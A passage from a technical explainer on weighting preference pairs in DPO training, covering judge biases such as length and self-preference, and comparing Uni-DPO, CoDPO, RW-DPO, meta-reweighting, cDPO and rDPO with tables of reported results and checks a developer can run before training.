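Each version should also get the same number of tuning trials, because tuning can matter more than the weights. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, and the choice changed the win rate by 5 to 10 points. Picking the best of many noisy runs also raises the score, even if all the settings are equally good. The best of three runs is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eleven is 1.6 above. Peng and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO as well as Uni-DPO, but Uni-DPO has more constants to adjust. They tried eleven values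 for the coefficient of its likelihood term alone, and they report how the performance weight's settings affect scores on Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks in their main results. For a fair comparison, each version's settings should be chosen on prompts that are not in the final test.

None of the control runs can correct for a benchmark judge that has the same biases as the judge that produced the weights. Suppose one model fills both roles and gives higher scores to bulleted lists. The real weights then favour pairs in which the bulleted response won, so the policy learns to write more lists and scores higher on the benchmark. Shuffling the weights removes this effect, so the real weights outperform the shuffled ones even if the lists don't improve the answers. Tsai and colleagues cite a measurement of how much judges favour models trained on their output. The average was about 24% when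 the same model generated the data and judged the result, and 3–9% when the two models only belonged to the same family.

The evaluator should therefore come from a different model family, and some of the evidence should not depend on a language model. Programs can check mathematics and code, and human readers can compare a few hundred answers without knowing which policy produced them. The report should also include average response length.

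If the budget allows only three versions, they should use uniform, real and shuffled weights. With nine seeds each, that is 27 training runs, all of which can use the same set of judge scores. Tsai and colleagues needed six to eight hours for a round of training on four A100 graphics cards, so the whole comparison would take seven to nine days on similar hardware.

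## When the judge is wrong, and weights that need no judge

A score-based weight is only as accurate as the judge's scores. Random errors differ each time the judge scores a response and add noise to the weights. Systematic errors recur every time, so the pairs on which the judge is confidently wrong can get some of the highest weights.

### Random error and systematic error

Suppose response A is truly one point better than response B, and the weight is Uni-DPO's $\sigma(0.7g)$. When similar pairs have labels in both directions, this weight adds 0.7 times the score gap to the best margin, as derived earlier. The table shows how a two-point error in the judge's gap changes the amount added. In the second row, the judge's gap is two points too high half the time and two points too low the other half.

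| Judge | Score gap, A minus B | Added to the best margin for A |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.70 |
| Random error of 2 points | 3 or −1 | 0.45 |
| Always 2 extra points for A | 3 | 2.10 |
| Always 2 extra points for B | −1 | −0.70 |

Random error in the judge's scores reduces their influence, so the policy moves back towards what training on the labels alone would produce. A systematic error of the same size can reverse the scores' effect, and averaging several scores doesn't remove that error.

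Suppose the judge adds two points to the longer response in every pair. A concise answer deserves a 7 and a rambling one a 6, but the labeller has wrongly preferred the rambling one. An accurate judge would give this pair a gap of −1 and a weight of 0.33. With the length bonus, the rambling answer gets 8, the gap becomes 1, and the weight doubles to 0.67. If the labeller had chosen correctly, the bonus would have cut the weight from 0.67 to 0.33. The wrong label therefore counts twice as much as the right one would have. If the weight is instead $2\sigma(0.7g)-1$, with negative values set to zero, the wrong label gets 0.34 and the right one would get 0.

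Over many similar pairs, the bonus multiplies the odds in favour of the longer response by $e^{1.4}$, or about 4. If two responses are equally good and the labels split evenly, the policy learns an 80% preference for the longer one.

A minimum gap can remove every wrong label and still leave a bias toward length. Suppose the same judge also chooses the preferred responses, and the true quality differences between the longer and shorter responses are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2. A longer response that wins only because of its 2-point bonus always has a gap below 2, so a minimum gap of 2 removes all of these mistakes. But a longer response passes the filter if it is better by any amount, while a shorter one has to be better by at least 4 points. About 96% of the remaining pairs therefore prefer the longer response, and the policy can learn from them to write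 at length.

### Measured biases

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) describes two kinds of inconsistency in language-model judges. A judge may change its verdict when the two answers swap places, and it may give one answer the higher score but prefer the other in a direct comparison. The second kind matters when a dataset's labels come from comparisons and its gaps from separate scores. A negative gap may then result only from the difference between the two methods, most often on close pairs, where small errors can reverse the order.

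Larger judges are not reliably better. On a test set with human labels, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the labels 72.8% of the time, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 64.8%, and their own 8-billion-parameter judge 76.8%. They trained this judge in three stages, one of which used pairs that differed in superficial features such as answer order, length and format. Without that stage, agreement fell by only 1.1 points. Overall agreement is therefore a poor test for bias, because a judge can become less biased without agreeing much more with people.

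The AlpacaEval results for Uni-DPO include a measure of length bias. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the evaluator and report average response lengths along with raw and length-controlled win rates. The table gives Uni-DPO's difference from SimPO, computed from their figures.

| Model | Length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Base | −7% | +2.4 | +4.4 |
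| Llama3-8B-Instruct | +5% | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +12% | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11% | +6.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +31% | +4.2 | +1.9 |

Controlling for length reduced Uni-DPO's advantage where its answers were longer, by about two thirds on Gemma, and increased it where they were shorter. The correction comes from a regression on the evaluator's verdicts, so it can also remove credit for useful content that took more space.

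Judges can also prefer a style to a correct answer. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) used a reward model's scores to choose the preferred responses to science questions from the ARC benchmark. In 58% of 12,580 pairs, the preferred response had the wrong answer. Their other statistics imply that nearly every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, so the reward model did worse than chance. This may partly reflect how they selected the pairs. But weights based on the same reward model's score gaps could not correct these labels, because the preferred response always had the higher score and every gap would be positive.

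Self-preference works like the length bonus. If a judge adds points to its own responses, pairs in which they win get too much weight. In 2025, Li and colleagues named a related problem preference leakage, in which the model that generates the training data is the same as, or related to, the model that later judges the result. Measurements cited by Tsai and colleagues suggest that switching to a sibling model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

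### Uni-DPO's change of judge

Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's scores with ArmoRM's to test whether Uni-DPO needs a strong judge. Both runs used the same preferred responses, so only the scores changed. The last column averages results on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, none of which needs a language-model judge.

| Source of scores, Llama3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | Six other tests |
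|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 65.0 |
| ArmoRM | 37.5 | 66.2 | 73.8 | 68.1 |
| None (SimPO) | 36.5 | 60.8 | 68.6 | 66.4 |

The Uni-DPO paper concludes that its method doesn't depend on a particularly strong judge, since it still beat SimPO with ArmoRM's scores. On Arena-Hard, however, the lead over SimPO shrank from 4.1 points to 1.0, which is only about 0.6 standard errors based on the published confidence intervals. The IFEval results support the conclusion better. The policy trained with ArmoRM's scores leads SimPO by more than 5 points, though other parts of Uni-DPO may account for that.

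The drop may instead have occurred because GPT-4o was also the evaluator on Arena-Hard. That would explain why the advantage of GPT-4o's scores disappears on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, and reverses on the six other tests.

A better judge of open-ended answers would also produce this result, because Arena-Hard tests such answers and the other benchmarks mostly don't. A third explanation is that GPT-4o supplied a second opinion, which would help even if it were no better a judge than ArmoRM. ArmoRM's scores should rarely contradict labels that ArmoRM chose, so few weights would fall below 0.5, but GPT-4o could disagree with those labels and reduce their weights. The difference of 3.1 points is also only about 1.9 standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs.

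In the earlier test on Llama3-8B-Base, scores from GPT-4, a model related to the evaluator, gave no advantage. This is only slight evidence against a shared-judge effect, because the quality weight made little difference in that test.

Evaluating both policies with a second, unrelated judge would help separate the explanations. If the policy trained on GPT-4o's scores leads only when GPT-4o evaluates it, the shared judge is the likely cause. ArmoRM can't be that second judge, because it supplied the other set of scores and all the labels. A third run could test the second-opinion explanation by using GPT-4o's scores only where they agree with ArmoRM's labels.

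### When scores and labels measure different things

A score can contradict a label without either being wrong. Liu and Yan study datasets in which the label reflects one quality and a separate score measures another, such as length, correctness or safety. In their HelpSteer2 data, people preferred the more helpful response, which was also the longer one in 57% of pairs. If the developer wants short answers, those 57% are conflict pairs. Plain DPO then makes the policy favour longer responses, an effect Liu and Yan call constraint drift.

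They propose a diagnosis that requires no training. Let the cost of a response be its length, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let $\Delta c$ be the preferred response's cost minus the dispreferred one's. The diagnostic compares the pairs that lower the cost with the pairs that raise it:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{\Delta c<0}|\Delta c|}{\sum_{\Delta c>0}\Delta c}.$$

This works at the start because every margin is zero, so DPO gives every pair the same gradient factor. It also assumes that learning either kind of pair changes the expected cost by the same amount per unit of $\Delta c$. If $\rho$ is at least 1, the pairs that lower the cost are sufficient, and Liu and Yan use plain DPO. Otherwise they reduce the conflict pairs' average weight to $\rho$. In a dataset built from GSM8K maths problems, where the label favoured the more detailed explanation, 71% of preferred responses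 had the wrong answer. There $\rho$ is 29/71, so the conflict pairs get an average weight of about 0.4.

Their method, CoDPO, sets these weights with the function

$$w=\exp\!\big[-(|g|/\tau)^8\big]$$

for a conflict pair with a score gap of $g$, and uses a weight of 1 for all other pairs. The constant $\tau$ is whatever value gives the right average. The high power makes the function close to a threshold. The weight is above 0.99 at half of $\tau$, 0.37 at $\tau$ and practically zero at 1.5 times $\tau$, so mild conflicts stay in and severe ones drop out. If the score records only right or wrong, every conflict has the same severity and every conflict pair gets the same weight.

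The balance changes as the margins grow, so CoDPO also shifts the margin inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-w\log\sigma(m+\beta\lambda\,\Delta c).$$

The shift weakens the push on conflict pairs and strengthens it on the others, like an offset with a different sign for each group. Training starts with a small $\lambda$ and, every 500 steps, raises it if the estimated cost on the training pairs has increased since the last check. The upper limit on $\lambda$ is the value that would, to a first approximation, cancel the initial drift without any weights. For the GSM8K pairs with $\beta=0.1$, that limit is about 8.4, which would give starting gradient factors of 0.30 for conflict pairs and 0.70 for the rest. These factors nearly balance the two groups, since conflict pairs make up 71% of the data and the rest 29%.

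For all six datasets that Liu and Yan tried, the diagnosis correctly predicted whether plain DPO would drift. This was a fairly easy test, because conflict pairs made up 56–71% of the five datasets where DPO drifted and only 2.5% of the sixth. Checking whether most pairs conflict would have given the same predictions.

CoDPO's own results are harder to interpret, because the paper gives two drift figures for plain DPO on the same model and data. The first column below comes from the main comparison and the second from a separate test of different conflict weights. Drift is measured in characters for HelpSteer2 and as the probability of a wrong answer for the others.

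| Dataset | DPO, main comparison | DPO, separate test | CoDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +59 | +20 | +18.7 |
| GSM8K | +0.129 | +0.059 | +0.082 |
| ARC | +0.055 | +0.019 | +0.046 |
| Math-Calc | +0.071 | +0.026 | +0.066 |

CoDPO reduces drift on all four datasets in the main comparison. But measured against the separate test, it barely reduces drift on HelpSteer2 and does worse on the other three. The discrepancy is more puzzling because the average probability that DPO gave to the preferred response was identical in both sets of results. These measurements use the two responses in each training pair, so they don't show whether the policy writes shorter or more accurate answers.

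CoDPO assumes that the score measures what the developer wants to protect. It provides no way to determine whether the score or the label is mistaken. For a general quality judge, the diagnostic becomes the sum of the positive score gaps divided by the total size of the negative ones. A judge that shares the labellers' bias toward longer responses would produce mostly positive gaps, so the diagnostic would show nothing to correct.

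### Reliability inferred from the policy

Other methods avoid the judge and infer a label's reliability from training itself. In RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability $q$, the chance that its label reports the true preference instead of the opposite. The probability of the observed label is then

$$q\,\sigma(m)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-m),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. At a margin of zero, the gradient factor is DPO's 0.5 multiplied by $2q-1$, the same as the earlier weight $1-2e$ with $e=1-q$.

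A trusted label has $q=1$, which gives plain DPO. Doubt about a label lowers $q$ and reduces the pair's influence, which reaches zero at $q=0.5$. At $q=0$, the policy trains on the pair with the two responses swapped.

Without a constraint, training could set $q$ to zero for every label that conflicts with the policy, treating the label as reversed. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that is zero at $q=1$, rises as $q$ falls, and levels off, so that reversing a label incurs a fixed penalty. They train with plain DPO first, then alternate between updating the reliabilities and training the policy. Before each reliability update, they divide the margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation. A label keeps $q=1$ unless the policy's margin is more than a set number of these standard deviations below zero.

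In the RW-DPO language-model experiment, that number was 0.85. With those settings, the update formula first assigns a reliability of 0.60 to a pair with a margin of −3 units, and repeated updates lower it to about 0.57. So in this experiment RW-DPO greatly reduces the influence of suspect labels but never reverses one.

Having only one label per pair also limits what any method can learn. A label that contradicts the true reward gap may have been flipped, or the annotator may have preferred the lower-reward response, which Bradley–Terry predicts will sometimes happen. Luo and colleagues prove that a method can find every flipped label if all true gaps are somewhat larger than the logarithm of the number of pairs. If a fixed share of the gaps stays below some constant and each label is as likely to be flipped as not, the chance of finding every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows. For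 20,000 pairs the logarithm is 9.9, which corresponds to a preference that people would get wrong once in 20,000 times, and real preference data is far less clear than that. A second label or an independent judge adds information that a better algorithm can't extract from the first label.

### RW-DPO with flipped labels

Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and trained for two epochs with three seeds. A reward model compared the resulting policies' answers with those of policies trained with DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. The comparison includes conservative DPO (cDPO), the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues (rDPO), and PLC-DPO, a 2026 method that uses the policy's margins to mix each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed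 label.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did not get worse as the share of flipped labels grew, while DPO lost more than 15 points. But RW-DPO's success can't come mainly from finding the flipped labels, because it assigned lower reliability to only 30–31% of them, and to 11–13% of the unflipped ones. PLC-DPO was no more likely to correct a flipped label than an unflipped one, yet it did equally well. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Part of the benefit probably comes from limiting how much any contradicted label can change the policy, whether or not the label is wrong.

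Detection worked much better in a simulation that flipped labels only on clear-cut pairs, where RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. The method relies on the policy's margins already separating good responses from bad, and language models separate them less sharply than the simulated model did. A second epoch raised the share of flags that were correct from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the flip rate.

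### Learning the weighting function

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to set the weights. It takes the model margin $m$ and the sum of the two implicit rewards, and outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which give the pair a weight of $\sigma(am+b)$. Earlier methods of this kind, called meta-learning, usually need a set of pairs with trustworthy labels to check whether the pair weights are good. Qu and colleagues replace that set with a consistency test.

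1. Make a trial update of the policy with the current weights.
2. Take other pairs from the noisy data, translate their prompts into Chinese and back into English, and leave the responses unchanged. The updated policy should still prefer the same response. Only pairs on which its preference is at least 60% confident count.
3. Estimate whether each training pair's update made the policy more consistent or less, and adjust the network to raise or lower the weights of such pairs.
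4. Recompute the weights and make the real update.

The third step would normally require a separate gradient for every pair. Qu and colleagues instead move the policy's parameters slightly in both directions along the gradient of the consistency loss and measure how each pair's DPO loss changes.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, using Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH). GPT-5.1 judged the method's answers to 800 prompts against those of plain DPO trained on the same noisy labels. The win score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means equal to DPO. The last column shows a version with no network and a fixed weight of $\sigma(m)$.

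| Task and flip rate | Mean weight, correct labels | Mean weight, flipped labels | Win score, learned weight | Win score, fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| HH, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| HH, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| HH, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

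The network gave flipped labels less weight, but on the dialogues at a flip rate of 40%, it weighted flipped and unflipped labels almost equally. The fixed weight achieved at least 74% of the gain over DPO in every setting. Each score has a standard error of up to 0.035 from the choice of prompts alone, so the network's advantage is clear in only two of the six settings. The fixed weight is worth trying first because it takes almost no extra computation.

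A policy can pass the consistency test and still be wrong. For example, a policy that always prefers the longer response will still prefer it after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back.

### One flip rate for every pair

cDPO and rDPO don't judge individual pairs at all, since both use a single flip probability $\varepsilon$. With $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m),$$

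$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The sign of the second term matters a lot in practice. The table compares the gradient factors for $\varepsilon=0.2$. It also includes RW-DPO with $q$ held at 0.8 and the fixed weight $\sigma(m)$. A negative margin means the policy contradicts the label.

| Loss | Margin −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
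| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| RW-DPO, q = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate in the tests of both Luo and colleagues and Qu and colleagues. The table suggests why. cDPO still pushes hard towards a label that the policy strongly contradicts, and it pulls back on pairs that the policy has learned. In the first experiment rDPO recovered part of DPO's loss, and in the second it beat DPO in all six settings. It pushes harder than DPO at every margin, which recovers the signal lost to noise but also makes each wrong label more forceful.

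Neither loss can protect the policy from errors that cluster in certain kinds of pairs, and both need a value for $\varepsilon$. Luo and colleagues supplied the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ is risky with rDPO. If 20% of labels are wrong and the developer enters 30%, the average loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

### A label the policy has not learned

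Weights computed from the policy can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the policy hasn't learned, because the margin may be negative in both cases. Suppose most of a dataset's preferred answers are confident and direct, but in a few medical pairs the preferred answer admits uncertainty. Training on the common pairs may push the margins on the medical pairs to −2. DPO's gradient factor for those pairs would then be 0.88. Multiplying by the fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ reduces it to 0.10, so the policy learns these pairs slowly, their margins stay negative, and their weights stay low.

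In Uni-DPO's performance weight, the same evidence counts as a sign that the pair is hard and correctly labelled, whereas in RW-DPO it counts as a sign that the label may be wrong. Which interpretation is right depends on the dataset and can't be determined from the policy's margin.

Systematic label errors make the problem worse because the policy learns them, and they then look normal. In another simulation by Luo and colleagues, whether a label was flipped depended on a feature unrelated to true preference. RW-DPO, which infers reliability from the policy, corrected almost none of the resulting error in direction. The angle between the learned and true preference directions was 0.57 for RW-DPO and 0.59 for DPO, compared with 0.15 for training on the correct labels.

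An independent judge helps most on pairs where the policy contradicts the label. If the judge agrees with the label, the pair is more likely to be hard than wrong and should keep its weight. If the judge also contradicts the label, the pair is a good candidate for relabelling. This works only if the judge doesn't share the policy's biases, so a judge that generated much of the policy's training data is a poor choice.

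### Checks before training

A developer can audit the highest-weighted pairs, where a confident mistake by the judge does the most damage. The developer draws 200 pairs from the top of the weight distribution and 200 from the whole dataset, then asks reviewers to judge them without seeing the labels or scores. If the labels are wrong in 5% of the first group and 15% of the second, the weights favour reliable labels. If the error rates are the same, the weights only concentrate training on fewer pairs. Even if the reviewers find no errors in 100 top pairs, the true error rate could still be 3%.

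**Compare the weights with length.** The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer, with and without the weights. If it rises from 57% to 70%, the weights are teaching length. Longer responses may really be better, however, so a fairer test uses fresh human choices and fits

$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\sigma(\eta g+\kappa\ell).$$

Here $g$ is the first response's score minus the second's, and $\ell$ is 1 if the first response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. A $\kappa$ near zero means length adds nothing to the score gap. The judge in the earlier example, with its two-point bonus, would give $\kappa=-2\eta$, and subtracting two points from the longer response would correct its gaps. The same regression can test for other biases, such as a judge's preference for its own answers.

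**It helps to add a second judge from another model family.** If two judges each pick the better response 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 62.5% of pairs and are right on 90% of those. Much higher agreement may mean that the judges are more accurate or that they make the same mistakes, and only human labels can be used to tell which. Pairs that the judges rank differently should get a low weight. For the other pairs, it is safer to put both judges' scores on the same scale and use the smaller score gap.

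**Capping the weights** limits the damage from any bias that the other checks miss. In the earlier invented dataset with weights of 1, 3 and 10, a cap of 3 lowers the strong pairs' share of the total weight from 40% to 17% and raises the effective sample size from 47% to 77% of the number of pairs.
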